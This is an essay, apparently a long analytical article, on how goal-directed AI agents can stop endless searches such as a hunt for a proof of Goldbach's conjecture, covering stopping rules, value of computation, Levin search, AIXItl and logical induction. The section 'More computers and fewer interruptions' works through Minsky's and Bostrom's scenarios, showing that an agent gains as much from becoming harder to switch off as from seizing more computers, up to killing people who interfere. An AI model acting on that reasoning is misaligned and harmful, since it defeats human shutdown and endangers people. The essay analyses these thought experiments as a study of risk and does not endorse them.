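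The insult is fair about where the fault lies, but Powell doesn't explain how the monitor would recognise a lack of progress. Checking for repetition is not enough, because the Goldbach search keeps moving on to new numbers. The monitor would have to determine whether the search was getting closer to an answer, and usually it could only guess. It could still limit how much time the agent spends on the search, which is enough to prevent a stall.

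Powell's comparison also raises the question of what controls the monitor, since the monitor is itself part of the agent's program. One participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* argued that if an AI can change what it values, the process it uses to do so is "the actual fixed value". If the AI can change that process too, whatever governs that change is fixed, and so on. The participant added that if the AI can rewrite itself completely, nobody can be confident about what it will do.

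Another participant objected that this stretches the word "goal" too far. Unstable systems also follow their code. If a machine built to make paperclips inevitably crashes when it runs its code, nobody concludes that crashing was its goal all along.

The objection seems right. An unchanging process for revising goals gives an agent a fixed program, but whether the agent also has a fixed goal depends on what the process does. Armstrong offers an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, we can assume making ice cream is one of its goals. The program that picks a random goal every midnight fails this test over any period longer than a day. Another example from the LessWrong debate is an AI programmed to do whatever its programmers tell it will make humans happy. That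 AI would probably pass, because it would keep following the programmers however often they changed their instructions.

The argument about what controls the monitor is still a problem for Clark. The process an agent with flexible goals uses to decide when to drop one can also get stuck. Suppose the agent drops a goal only after proving that it cannot achieve it. If it wants to settle a statement that is true but unprovable in its system, and cannot prove that the statement is unprovable, it will keep the goal forever. To be sure of escaping, it needs a process that can act without a proof, but such a process could just as well suspend the search and leave the goal in place.

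### Two agents give up on Goldbach

Suppose a thrifty agent and a jaded agent have both spent years on Goldbach's conjecture and stop on the same day. Each thinks another month of searching has a 2 per cent chance of success. The search would use computing time that could produce other work worth 5 points.

The thrifty agent still gives settling the conjecture a score of 100. It suspends the search under its stopping rule because another month of searching has an expected value of 2 and would use resources worth 5. The jaded agent has lost interest, and its score for settling the conjecture has fallen from 100 to 0. For this agent, another month has an expected value of 0 and would still use resources worth 5. Both agents turn to the same other work, so an outside observer could not tell them apart.

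If the agents had enough computation that searching took nothing away from their other work, the thrifty agent would resume its search, because a 2 per cent chance of 100 points is better than no chance. The jaded agent would have no reason to resume, because success would be worth nothing to it. If the conjecture is true but unprovable in the thrifty agent's system, that agent's search would never end, but it wouldn't stall, because all its other work would continue.

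This test would misjudge an agent whose programmers had given it a timer that cancelled any search after a year. That agent would stay away from Goldbach even when computation was free, although it wanted the answer as much as ever. We could detect that it still wanted the answer by offering each agent a finished proof for 10 points. The agent with the timer and the thrifty agent would both buy the proof, since each values the answer at 100, but the jaded agent would not.

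Only the jaded agent changed its final goals, but the thrifty agent left the search on the same day, and the agent with the timer would have left within a year. Giving up a goal is therefore only one way out of an endless search. Clark's conclusion that a mind needs to be able to drop its goals would follow only if there were no other way out.

### What human boredom does

People who get bored with a problem can resemble either agent. A mathematician who returns to Goldbach's conjecture when someone invents a new technique is like the thrifty agent, and one who wouldn't read a proof even if given one is like the jaded agent.

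Some psychological theories suggest that boredom mostly serves to keep people from wasting their attention. In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and three colleagues proposed that mental effort feels unpleasant because the mind can do only a few demanding things at once. The feeling reflects the opportunity cost of the current activity, which is the value of the best alternative it displaces. Zachary Wojtowicz, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein proposed an opportunity-cost theory of boredom itself in 2019. On this view boredom acts like a stopping rule, pushing people to move their attention to something more valuable.

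Hal Finney's joke about the Goldbach program had already come close to this idea. In Clark's quotation, the bored program added that it had better things to do with its time, which is a complaint about opportunity cost. Clark's reply about the halting problem did not address this complaint, because the program could determine that it had better things to do without determining whether the search would ever stop.

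Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, suggests in *In Praise of Boredom* that evolution may have given us boredom so that we would explore as well as exploit what we already knew. But he argues that people now want novelty for its own sake, so it has become one of our final goals. A person may leave a comfortable and well-paid routine for something less rewarding simply because it is new. One reader of the essay doubted that this was true of everyone, since many people seem content to succeed in the same way year after year.

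Yudkowsky values boredom only within limits. He thinks we should seek novelty at a middle level, in activities that can still teach us something, and should not get bored with breathing or with changing our beliefs in response to evidence. A mind that could get bored with anything could tire of the habits that make it intelligent, as in his example of a scientist who gets bored with updating on evidence and decides to believe whatever people post on the internet forum 4chan.

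### Whether an AI would get bored

In the same essay Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent need not share our boredom. Every agent has to balance exploration and exploitation, but he says boredom isn't the most efficient way to do it. His example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it spends a lot of effort looking for better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As new ideas become harder to find, it spends less time thinking and more time on production. It then repeats the best method it knows without ever getting bored.

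Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same view in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is an AI that wants to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. They write that by default it wouldn't get bored, and that if it did, it wouldn't be bored by the same things as a human. The AI isn't looking for fun, so making cubes isn't a mistake about what is fun.

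In *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, Andreas Elpidorou, a philosopher who studies boredom, thinks it would be foolish to claim that intelligent machines will certainly get bored, and equally foolish to ignore the possibility. This does not directly contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who allow that an AI might have some form of boredom. Elpidorou worries that a bored superintelligence could be dangerous, whereas Clark hoped that boredom would keep minds sane.

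If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody should count on an AI to get bored with Goldbach's conjecture and stop working on it. That is a good reply to the part of Clark's argument that relies on boredom, but even an agent that cannot get bored needs a stopping rule, because it has limited time, has other uses for that time, and cannot recognise every hopeless search. The paperclip maker in Yudkowsky's essay handles a similar problem by cutting back its research when the research is no longer worthwhile. Its ranking of outcomes stays the same throughout and gives it a reason to stop searching.

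## When an agent with a fixed goal stops searching

The thrifty agent stopped working on Goldbach's conjecture when another month of searching was worth less than a month of its other work. An agent with a fixed utility function can often calculate in advance roughly when it will reach that point. The calculation is simplest when the agent only has to give an answer, without a proof.

### An agent that only has to answer

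Suppose someone asks an agent whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Its utility function gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for computing, and it is 99 per cent confident that the conjecture is true. If it answers "yes" now, its expected utility is 0.99. Becoming certain first would raise that to at most 1, a gain of 0.01, so the agent would turn down a conclusive check that carried a penalty of 0.02.

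Most computations are worth much less than 0.01, because they are unlikely to change the answer. If a calculation would leave the agent either 97 or 99.9 per cent confident, the agent would answer "yes" in both cases, so the calculation is worth nothing. Testing the next million even numbers is worth only the probability that one of them is a counterexample.

Hay, Russell and colleagues proved a general version of this limit in *Selecting Computations* (2014). Their agent can run any number of computations before choosing among several options, but each computation lowers its utility by c. The value of perfect information is how much its expected utility would rise if it learned the value of every option before choosing. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For the agent that is 99 per cent sure, if each computation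 lowers utility by 0.0001, this is at most 100 computations on average. They also proved that the best policy stops with probability one.

The limit is on the average length of a run, so a single run can go on longer. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the uncertain option before choosing. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each failure halves them. If each simulation subtracts a suitably small amount from the agent's utility, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two.

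But successes and failures could keep alternating. The chance of returning to even odds after two simulations is 4/9 (1/3 in the paper, apparently a slip), so the chance that the agent is still undecided after 20 is (4/9)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 3,300. The agent could in principle go on for ever, just as a fair coin could come up heads for ever, but the probability of this is zero.

In some problems, there is a fixed limit on how many simulations an agent should run before acting. Hay and colleagues show that if one option's success rate is known and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the amount each simulation subtracts from the agent's payoff. If c is 0.001, the limit is 247.

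### An agent that needs a proof

Now suppose the agent has to produce a proof. The proof is worth 100, and each day of searching displaces other work worth 1 that the computers could be doing. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a findable proof exists, meaning one its method would eventually reach. If there is one, the waiting time is exponential with a mean of 10 days, so a findable proof that hasn't turned up after a month has the same chance of turning up the next day as it had on the first day.

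A findable proof might not exist because the conjecture is false, because it is true but unprovable in the agent's system, or because the proof is beyond the agent's method. The agent doesn't need to know which of these is the case, only that the probability of a findable proof is 50 per cent. How it could arrive at such a figure is a separate problem.

Every day without a proof makes a findable one less likely. Imagine 1,000 conjectures like this, 500 of which have findable proofs. After 10 days, the agent would on average still be missing 500/e of those proofs, or about 184. It would have 684 unsolved conjectures, so the probability that any one of them has a findable proof would be 184/684, or 27 per cent. In general, after t days without a proof, the probability is

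p(t) = 0.5e<sup>−t/10</sup> / (0.5e<sup>−t/10</sup> + 0.5) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>t/10</sup>).

If a findable proof exists, searching earns 100 points per 10 days on average, or 10 a day. The agent isn't sure that one exists, so it multiplies this rate by p(t). It should continue while p(t) × 100/10 > 1, that is, while p(t) is above 10 per cent. The probability falls to 10 per cent when e<sup>t/10</sup> = 9, so the agent stops after 10 × ln 9, or about 22, days.

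| Days without a proof | Probability of a findable proof | Expected gain per day of search | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 12% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 22 | 10% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 30 | 5% | 0.5 | 1 |

The probability keeps falling as long as the search fails, so if one more day of searching isn't worthwhile, no later day will be either.

An agent that follows this rule finds a proof four times out of nine. On average, it searches for 15.4 days and has a net gain of about 29 points. One in ten of the searches it abandons would have succeeded. Any rule that ends every endless search has to make this kind of mistake. Half the time, an agent that never gave up would lose 1 point a day forever.

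The agent values the proof at 100 throughout, even after it stops searching. If the cost of computing then halved, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent and the stopping time would rise to 10 × ln 19 days, or about 29, so the agent would resume searching for another week.

A more valuable proof justifies a longer search, but how much longer depends on what the agent believes about waiting times. If it believes the waiting time is exponential, it would search for 115 days for a proof worth 1,000,000 points, only about five times as long as for a proof worth 100 points. Waiting times might instead vary more widely, with half of findable proofs turning up within 10 days, three quarters within 30 and nine tenths within 90. The agent would then give up on the 100-point proof after 17 days and on the million-point proof after more than eight years.

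### The value of computation

These calculations treat a computation as an action that uses resources and may bring a benefit. Hay and colleagues trace the idea to work in the 1960s on the value of information. In 1968, I. J. Good proposed using it to control a chess program's search. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory of how an agent should choose its computations, and applied it to a program that played the board game Othello.

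The central quantity in their theory is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and takes the action that looks best.

If the agent considers only one more computation c before it acts, the value is

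VOC(c) = E[max U after c] − max U now − cost(c),

where "max U" is the expected utility of the best available action. For the agent that is 99 per cent sure, a conclusive check makes the first term 1 and the second 0.99, which leaves 0.01 minus the cost of the check.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald acknowledged that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. Looking one step ahead is a shortcut, but it tends to make agents stop too early. Suppose a proof is worth 100 days of work and needs two lemmas, each of which takes a day and is worth nothing without the other. An agent that looks only one day ahead expects to lose a day and gain nothing, so it never starts.

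Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the shortcut calls for another computation, the best policy does too, so the shortcut never stops too late. They also proved that stopping is the best policy if the shortcut would stop now and in every situation that could follow. The 22-day search satisfies a similar condition, because the expected gain from another day only falls as the search continues.

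Designers of current AI systems use the same reasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to how much a language model reasons, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to agents that operate software through its graphical interface.

### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes thought. An agent that wants to stop at the best possible moment has to decide how long to spend finding that moment, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this Hamlet's problem. The paper proposes accepting a less than optimal decision at the highest level, and questions whether "optimal" means anything for an analysis that can always go further.

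Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by comparing whole programs. Each program a machine can run produces some behaviour, which has an expected utility in the agent's environment. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program for its machine has a higher expected utility. In symbols, the best program is l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, **E**), where V is expected utility, l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and **E** is the set of environments the agent might face.

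Their example is chess under tournament rules on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. The memory holds 2<sup>26</sup> bits, so there are 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> possible programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results. A program that always found the right move but took 10<sup>50</sup> times too long would lose on time. The best program might use a crude rule to decide how long to think. Any time it spends on that rule already affects its results, so there is no further level to optimise.

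The designer of the proof-seeking agent could therefore work out the 10 per cent threshold once and write it into the program. Applying it each day would take almost no computation. The threshold needn't be very exact, since stopping after 22 days gives an expected gain of 29.0 points, compared with 27.5 after 15 days and 27.8 after 30. A long investigation into the best stopping time could easily lose more than it gained.

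Choosing the best program can still be very hard for the designer. Russell and Subramanian found the best program only for simple agents, such as a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult for more complex ones. To avoid stalling, though, an agent needs only a program with a tolerable stopping rule.

Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program that runs procedures designed for deadlines of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. In their example, when it runs on a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for one particular pattern of deadlines. But in general it needs information about how utility depends on time to stop at the right moment. They treat deadlines and the harm from delay as part of the utility function, so an agent that stops because more delay would lower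 its utility is following its fixed goal.

### Sharing time and capping it

An agent can also avoid stalling by dividing its time among several attempts, even if it never gives up on any of them. Leonid Levin's universal search method, published in 1973, works this way. Levin later recalled noticing that Andrei Kolmogorov's ideas about complexity led to an algorithm that is optimal, up to a constant factor, for any search problem.

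*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Levin search, which runs all possible programs in parallel and gives each program of length l bits a fraction 2<sup>−l</sup> of the time. The search checks the programs' outputs and halts when it finds a correct solution.

Hutter also describes a simpler version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Suppose the agent uses this method to look for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, and program 1 gets stuck in a loop. Program 1 will waste half the computer's time forever, but the other programs will still get the other half. If program 10 needs a million steps to print a proof and have it checked, the search will finish within about 1.02 billion steps, whatever the other programs do.

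Levin search can be far faster than checking every string in order of length, because it soon reaches a long proof if a short program can print it quickly. But each extra bit of program length halves the program's share of the running time, so a 300-bit program gets about one step in every 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

The time limit holds only if a solution exists. If Goldbach's conjecture has no proof in the agent's system, every program will fail and Levin search will never end. Sharing time prevents one hopeless program from blocking the others, but the agent still needs a separate rule for when to give up on all of them. It could instead run Levin search in the background with a small share of its time, so that an endless search would not stall it.

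Hutter's AIXItl applies a time cap to an agent that acts in the world. Its fixed goal is to maximise its expected future reward. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes, the designer chooses a maximum program length l and a maximum time t for each cycle of perception and action. Before acting at all, AIXItl goes through every possible proof of a chosen length to find programs that provably never overestimate the reward they can expect. It keeps those of length l or less. In each cycle, it then

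- runs each program it has kept for at most t steps
- stops any program that has not produced an output by then, and gives it a rating of zero
- takes the action proposed by the program that predicts the highest reward
- receives new input from the environment and begins the next cycle.

A program that spent the whole cycle on Goldbach's conjecture would get a rating of zero and AIXItl would follow another program, so every cycle still ends with an action. A program could work on the conjecture over several cycles, as long as it proposed an action in each one.

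AIXItl shows that an agent can keep a fixed goal and still act in every cycle, although nobody could build it at a useful size. Its computation time per cycle grows in proportion to 2<sup>l</sup>, where l is the maximum program length in bits, and a limit of 100 bits already allows about 10<sup>30</sup> programs.

The preparation takes longer still, and AIXItl cannot cut it short. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, imagines an environment in which the best strategy is to keep pressing a lever that gives a reward. AIXItl would go through all its proofs before pressing the lever once. The preparation is finite, but it stalls the agent because the design ignores how much time this stage takes.

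### When searching costs the agent nothing

The proof-seeking agent stops after 22 days because it loses 1 point for each day of searching. If it lost 0.01 points a day, it would stop after 69 days, and at a millionth of a point a day, after 161. With no penalty, it would have no stopping time. The probability 1/(1 + e<sup>t/10</sup>) gets smaller every day but never reaches zero, so another day of searching would always have a positive expected value.

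A reward that shrinks with time does not solve this problem. Schmidhuber uses Goldbach's conjecture as an example goal for his Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be useful. The reward for settling the conjecture is 1/t, where t is the time taken to produce and verify a proof or disproof. An answer after a million steps would still earn a millionth, so a machine with no other source of reward would never have a reason to stop unless it became certain of failure. If other work earned even a small fixed reward per step, the search would eventually stop being worthwhile.

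A search doesn't cause a stall if it uses no resources the agent needs for anything else. An agent that ranks settling the conjecture above everything else is a more serious case, because it has effectively no reason to limit the search, even if the search uses every computer on Earth. Clark was right that an agent like this might never stop.

### More computers and fewer interruptions

Marvin Minsky suggested that an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In Nick Bostrom's version, the AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom predicts that an AI that will not give up on a mathematical question will gather resources without limit, while Clark predicts that it will get stuck in a loop.

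A patient agent has a reason to want more computers, because machines break and their owners sometimes switch them off. Faster computers make the agent more likely to find a proof before that happens. If it could search undisturbed for ever, they would only bring the proof sooner. Suppose a findable proof exists and the agent finds it at an average rate of 0.1 per day, while something ends the search for good at an average rate of 0.01 per day. The chance that the proof comes first is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91 per cent.

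With ten times the computing power, the agent would find the proof ten times as fast, and its chance of success would rise to 99 per cent. Reducing the rate of interruptions to a tenth would have the same effect. If the agent finds the proof at rate r and interruptions come at rate s, its chance of success is r/(r + s). This depends only on the ratio of r to s, so gaining computing power and becoming harder to switch off help in the same way. That fits the version of Minsky's story in which the AI kills people to stop them interfering. The agent would never have enough of these advantages, because another tenfold improvement would raise its chance to 99.9 per cent.

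The right prediction depends on what the agent can do. A program that can only test numbers and check proofs will keep doing that, as Clark expected. An agent that can plan will notice that other actions also raise its chance of success. Clark's argument is about general intelligence, which presumably includes planning, so Bostrom's prediction seems more plausible. However, both predictions come from thought experiments, and Bostrom's assumes an agent that consistently maximises its expected utility.

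Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that the effects of even a dull goal depend on how powerful the AI is. They expect a weak AI with the goal of making paperclips to improve industrial production. They write that a naive version of the same goal requires a very powerful AI to take control of the Earth's resources.

Giving the agent something to lose by searching does not always prevent harm to people, because the agent considers only the losses in its utility function. If that function includes its electricity bill but nothing about people, the agent will save electricity and ignore any harm to people. It might stop searching after 22 days and still do a great deal of damage in that time.

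### Checking a finished proof

Finding a proof doesn't necessarily end the agent's work, because it can always check the proof again. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it tests whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specifications. Each further test adds less certainty, but if nothing else is worth more to the agent, it will go on testing and gather resources to test more.

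Here too, a small penalty for each check is enough to make the agent stop. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent has a 1 per cent doubt about its proof. Each check removes half the remaining doubt, because the agent can repair any mistake it finds. The first check is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, and an endless series 0.01 in total. If the penalty is 0.0001 per check, the agent stops after the sixth, because the seventh is worth less than that. With no penalty, another check is always worthwhile.

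Real doubts don't halve with every check. Suppose the agent has written its proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Running Lean a second time could reveal a temporary hardware fault, but probably not a bug in Lean itself. The agent would need an independent proof-checker to find such a bug, and that checker might have bugs of its own.

An agent that starts with some doubt cannot reach complete certainty through a finite number of fallible checks. If it has to be certain before doing anything else, it will keep checking forever. The same thing would happen to an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips or multiplying two numbers, so the problem does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

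The designers could tell the agent to stop once its confidence passes a threshold, but the agent must be able to reach that threshold. If it is only 99.99 per cent sure that its proof-checker works, and everything it does depends on that checker, it can never become 99.9999 per cent sure of its proof. To pass a threshold that high, it would have to look for other kinds of evidence, and it might gather resources to do so.

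### Charging the agent for its effects on the world

Armstrong and Levinstein propose a utility function that gives the agent a broader reason to stop:

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R is a penalty for the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They want u to have an upper limit that the agent can easily get close to, while R has no limit. If u runs from 0 to 1 and the agent expects 0.99, further work can add at most 0.01. A plan that increases μR by more than this is not worth carrying out, which should rule out dismantling the Solar System to check a proof.

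The hard part is defining R. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing how the world would probably go if the AI were switched on with how it would go if a chance fault kept the AI off. One version would track millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI that took over the world's resources would presumably disturb many of these at once.

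But everything an AI does has some effect, and many small effects grow unpredictably over time, so the penalty has to distinguish important changes from trivial ones. The agent may do nothing useful if μ is too high, and the penalty will not restrain it if μ is too low.

The formula also requires the agent to weigh its task against its impact on the world. If the agent ranked settling Goldbach's conjecture above everything else, including R, the penalty would only break ties. The agent would choose the less destructive of two plans with exactly the same chance of success, but it would still choose a far more destructive plan for a slightly better chance.

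## What an agent can believe about a statement it cannot prove

The agent that only had to answer was 99 per cent confident in Goldbach's conjecture, and the agent that needed a proof initially put the chance that a findable one existed at 50 per cent. Each agent's credence, the probability it assigned to a statement, affected when it stopped. Neither could have got its credence from the ordinary rules of probability, because those rules require certainty about any statement that has a proof.

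### Doubt about logical facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons we might be unable to predict a computer's output. We might not know its input, perhaps because a coin toss decided it. Or we might know exactly what the program does but not have had time to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd. Thinking longer can resolve only the second kind of doubt, called logical uncertainty, because the answer follows from what we already know.

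The rules of probability don't allow for this kind of doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit, even if they haven't calculated it. I. J. Good wrote about this problem as early as 1950.

An agent that obeyed the rules would give credence 1 to every statement its system proves and credence 0 to every statement the system refutes. If its credence in Goldbach's conjecture were 99 per cent, the system could neither prove nor refute the conjecture, which would mean that the conjecture was true. Oddly, anyone who learned the agent's credence could therefore be certain of it.

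No program could be such an agent. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable set of credences obeys the rules and gives 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Suppose a program could calculate such credences. It could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and keep either the sentence or its negation each time, so that everything kept so far had a joint probability above zero. At least one of the two choices would always work, and the program could find it by calculating both probabilities to more and more decimal places until one was clearly above zero. The program would then produce a consistent list that contained every theorem and settled every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

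An agent could also build up confidence in a general claim from its instances. Under a rule named after the logician Haim Gaifman, the credence that every even number passes Goldbach's test is the limit of the credences that the first 10, 100, 1,000 and more pass. If the conjecture is true, each of these finite claims has a proof and so a credence of 1, and the limit is also 1. If the conjecture is false, the limit is 0. Mercier and colleagues show that the rule gives every true statement of arithmetic a credence of 1 and every false one a credence of 0. It follows from a theorem of Alfred Tarski's that no formula of arithmetic can define such credences, so no program can calculate them.

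### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues instead let an agent break the rules for a while, as long as nobody can take advantage of its mistakes for ever. They treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. In one of their examples Goldbach's conjecture trades at 98 cents, which is a credence of 98 per cent. Each day:

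- a slow process of deduction adds to a list of theorems (on day n, the list might contain everything with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic)
- the agent sets its prices
- traders, which are programs that can see all the prices so far, place orders to buy and sell.

Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then, and each share it buys afterward earns a certain profit of 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues call this unlimited gain from a limited risk "exploiting" the market.

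Some sentences never get a proof or a disproof, so their shares never pay out. The definition therefore uses the value a trader's shares would have under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems listed so far. Suppose the list includes "A or B", but neither A nor B has a proof. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10 under every such assignment. If it could keep doing this, it would exploit the market without learning which sentence was true.

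A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to choose its orders on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price on the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the trader switches gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells. Garrabrant and colleagues use the existence of such prices to construct a logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, then searches for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

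This requirement implies many good properties, including that prices converge. If the price of Goldbach's conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time.

Agents that learn from proofs in the ordinary way can lack this stability. Suppose an agent gives A and B a credence of 50 per cent each and treats them as independent. A proof that A implies B removes the case where A is true and B is false, leaving three equally likely cases. The agent's credence in A falls to 33 per cent and in B rises to 67 per cent. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can use this effect to push an agent's credence in an unsettled statement up or down almost at will, without telling it anything false. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a method by Sam Eisenstat that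 prevents this. Logical inductors also avoid endless swings, because their prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in.

A logical inductor can also learn patterns in true statements before it has the proofs. Suppose a program quickly writes out a series of true statements whose proofs keep getting longer. From some point on, the inductor will price the nth statement close to $1 by day n, even if its proof would take centuries to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of pi, the inductor learns to give each one a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

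### A doubt that never goes away

The logical inductor's credence in Goldbach's conjecture tends to 1 if the conjecture has a proof in the system, and to 0 if there is a counterexample. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, the credence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

To see why, imagine a trader with $1 that wants shares in "Goldbach's conjecture is false". It buys one when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than its dollar. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. Deduction would never rule out that the conjecture is false, so there would always be an assignment of truth values under which each share was worth $1. The trader would be exploiting the market, so the price cannot approach zero, and some doubt about the conjecture must remain.

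This doubt is reasonable for an agent that relies only on the axioms. If Peano arithmetic cannot prove the conjecture, then some structure satisfies all its axioms and still contains a counterexample, which is larger than every ordinary number. The agent cannot use the axioms to rule out being in such a structure. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the remaining doubt is at least C × 2<sup>−κ</sup>, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. The minimum is therefore higher for sentences that are simpler to state.

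An observer who could see the limit of the agent's credence would know whether the conjecture was true, since a limit above 0 would mean that it was. But the agent sees only one day's credence at a time and never knows how far it is from the limit.

In practice the doubt would rarely affect what the agent does. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a program never stops, a logical inductor learns not to expect it to stop within any time that can be calculated in advance. For example, its credence on day n that the program will stop within 10<sup>n</sup> steps approaches zero as n grows, and the same is true for functions that grow far faster. Suppose the agent sat next to the hydrogen bomb that Clark imagined attaching to the Goldbach program. If the conjecture were true but unprovable, the agent would become almost certain that the bomb would not explode during the lifetime of the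 universe, but it would never be quite sure that the bomb would never explode.

### Why certainty would have a cost

At a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that there is a drawback to an agent becoming fully convinced of every true Goldbach-type statement after seeing enough examples. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), such an agent must, in the long run, give arbitrarily low credence to some short true statements at the next level of complexity.

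Statements at this level, which logicians call Π<sub>2</sub>, have the form "for every number x there is a number y that passes a mechanical check". The twin prime conjecture is one, since it claims that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

A self-referential sentence shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a program calculates the agent's credences each day, and they converge to limits that obey the rules of probability. Let D be the sentence "on infinitely many days, the agent's credence in D is below 1 per cent". Gödel's coding allows D to be written in arithmetic. D is a Π<sub>2</sub> statement because it means that after every day there is a later one on which the credence is below 1 per cent.

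Suppose D is false. Then from some day on, say day 500, the agent's credence in D is always at least 1 per cent. This is a true Goldbach-type statement, since a program can check each day's credence, so the agent becomes convinced of it. But it implies that D is false, so the agent's credence in D must fall towards zero, dropping below 1 per cent at some point after day 500. This is a contradiction, so D is true. The agent's credence in D is then below 1 per cent on infinitely many days, and its limit can be no higher than 1 per cent. The same argument works for any other threshold, such as one in a million.

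An agent with these credences would accept about 1 point for a ticket worth 100 points if D is true. D is contrived, and the theorem does not show that the agent would be wrong about anything its owners care about. But engineers care about some statements of this form, such as the claim that a system will eventually answer every request it receives. An agent that wrongly disbelieved such a statement could reject a design that works.

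The theorem therefore counts in favour of the logical inductor's permanent doubt and against rules like Gaifman's. Garrabrant and colleagues cite it as the reason that a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and others for assigning probabilities to logical sentences has no computable approximation.

### When a program keeps running

An agent might also treat how long a program has run as evidence about whether it will stop. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay consider a random N-bit program and a random running time, chosen from a probability distribution fixed in advance. They show that for any k, one can calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2<sup>−k</sup> of ever stopping.

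The probability cannot be the share of programs still running at time T that eventually stop, because that would contradict Turing's theorem. There are only 2<sup>N</sup> programs of N bits, so a share below 2<sup>−N</sup> would have to be zero. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by running all of these programs until time T and concluding that the ones still going would never stop.

Instead, the probability depends mostly on how likely Calude and Stay assume long running times to be, and any distribution over the whole numbers gives little weight to very large ones. For one of their distributions, T is k steps plus a constant. If the constant were small, an agent that took this literally would be almost certain that a program still running after a few hundred steps would never stop, even though ordinary computers run programs that finish normally after billions of steps.

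The other argument is more informative. If an N-bit program stops after exactly t steps, then "run this program and count the steps" describes t in not much more than N bits. Most large numbers have no description that short, so after roughly 2<sup>2N</sup> steps the program can stop only at rare, easily described times. Some programs do stop at such times, such as a short program that counts to 10 to the power 10<sup>100</sup> and then stops.

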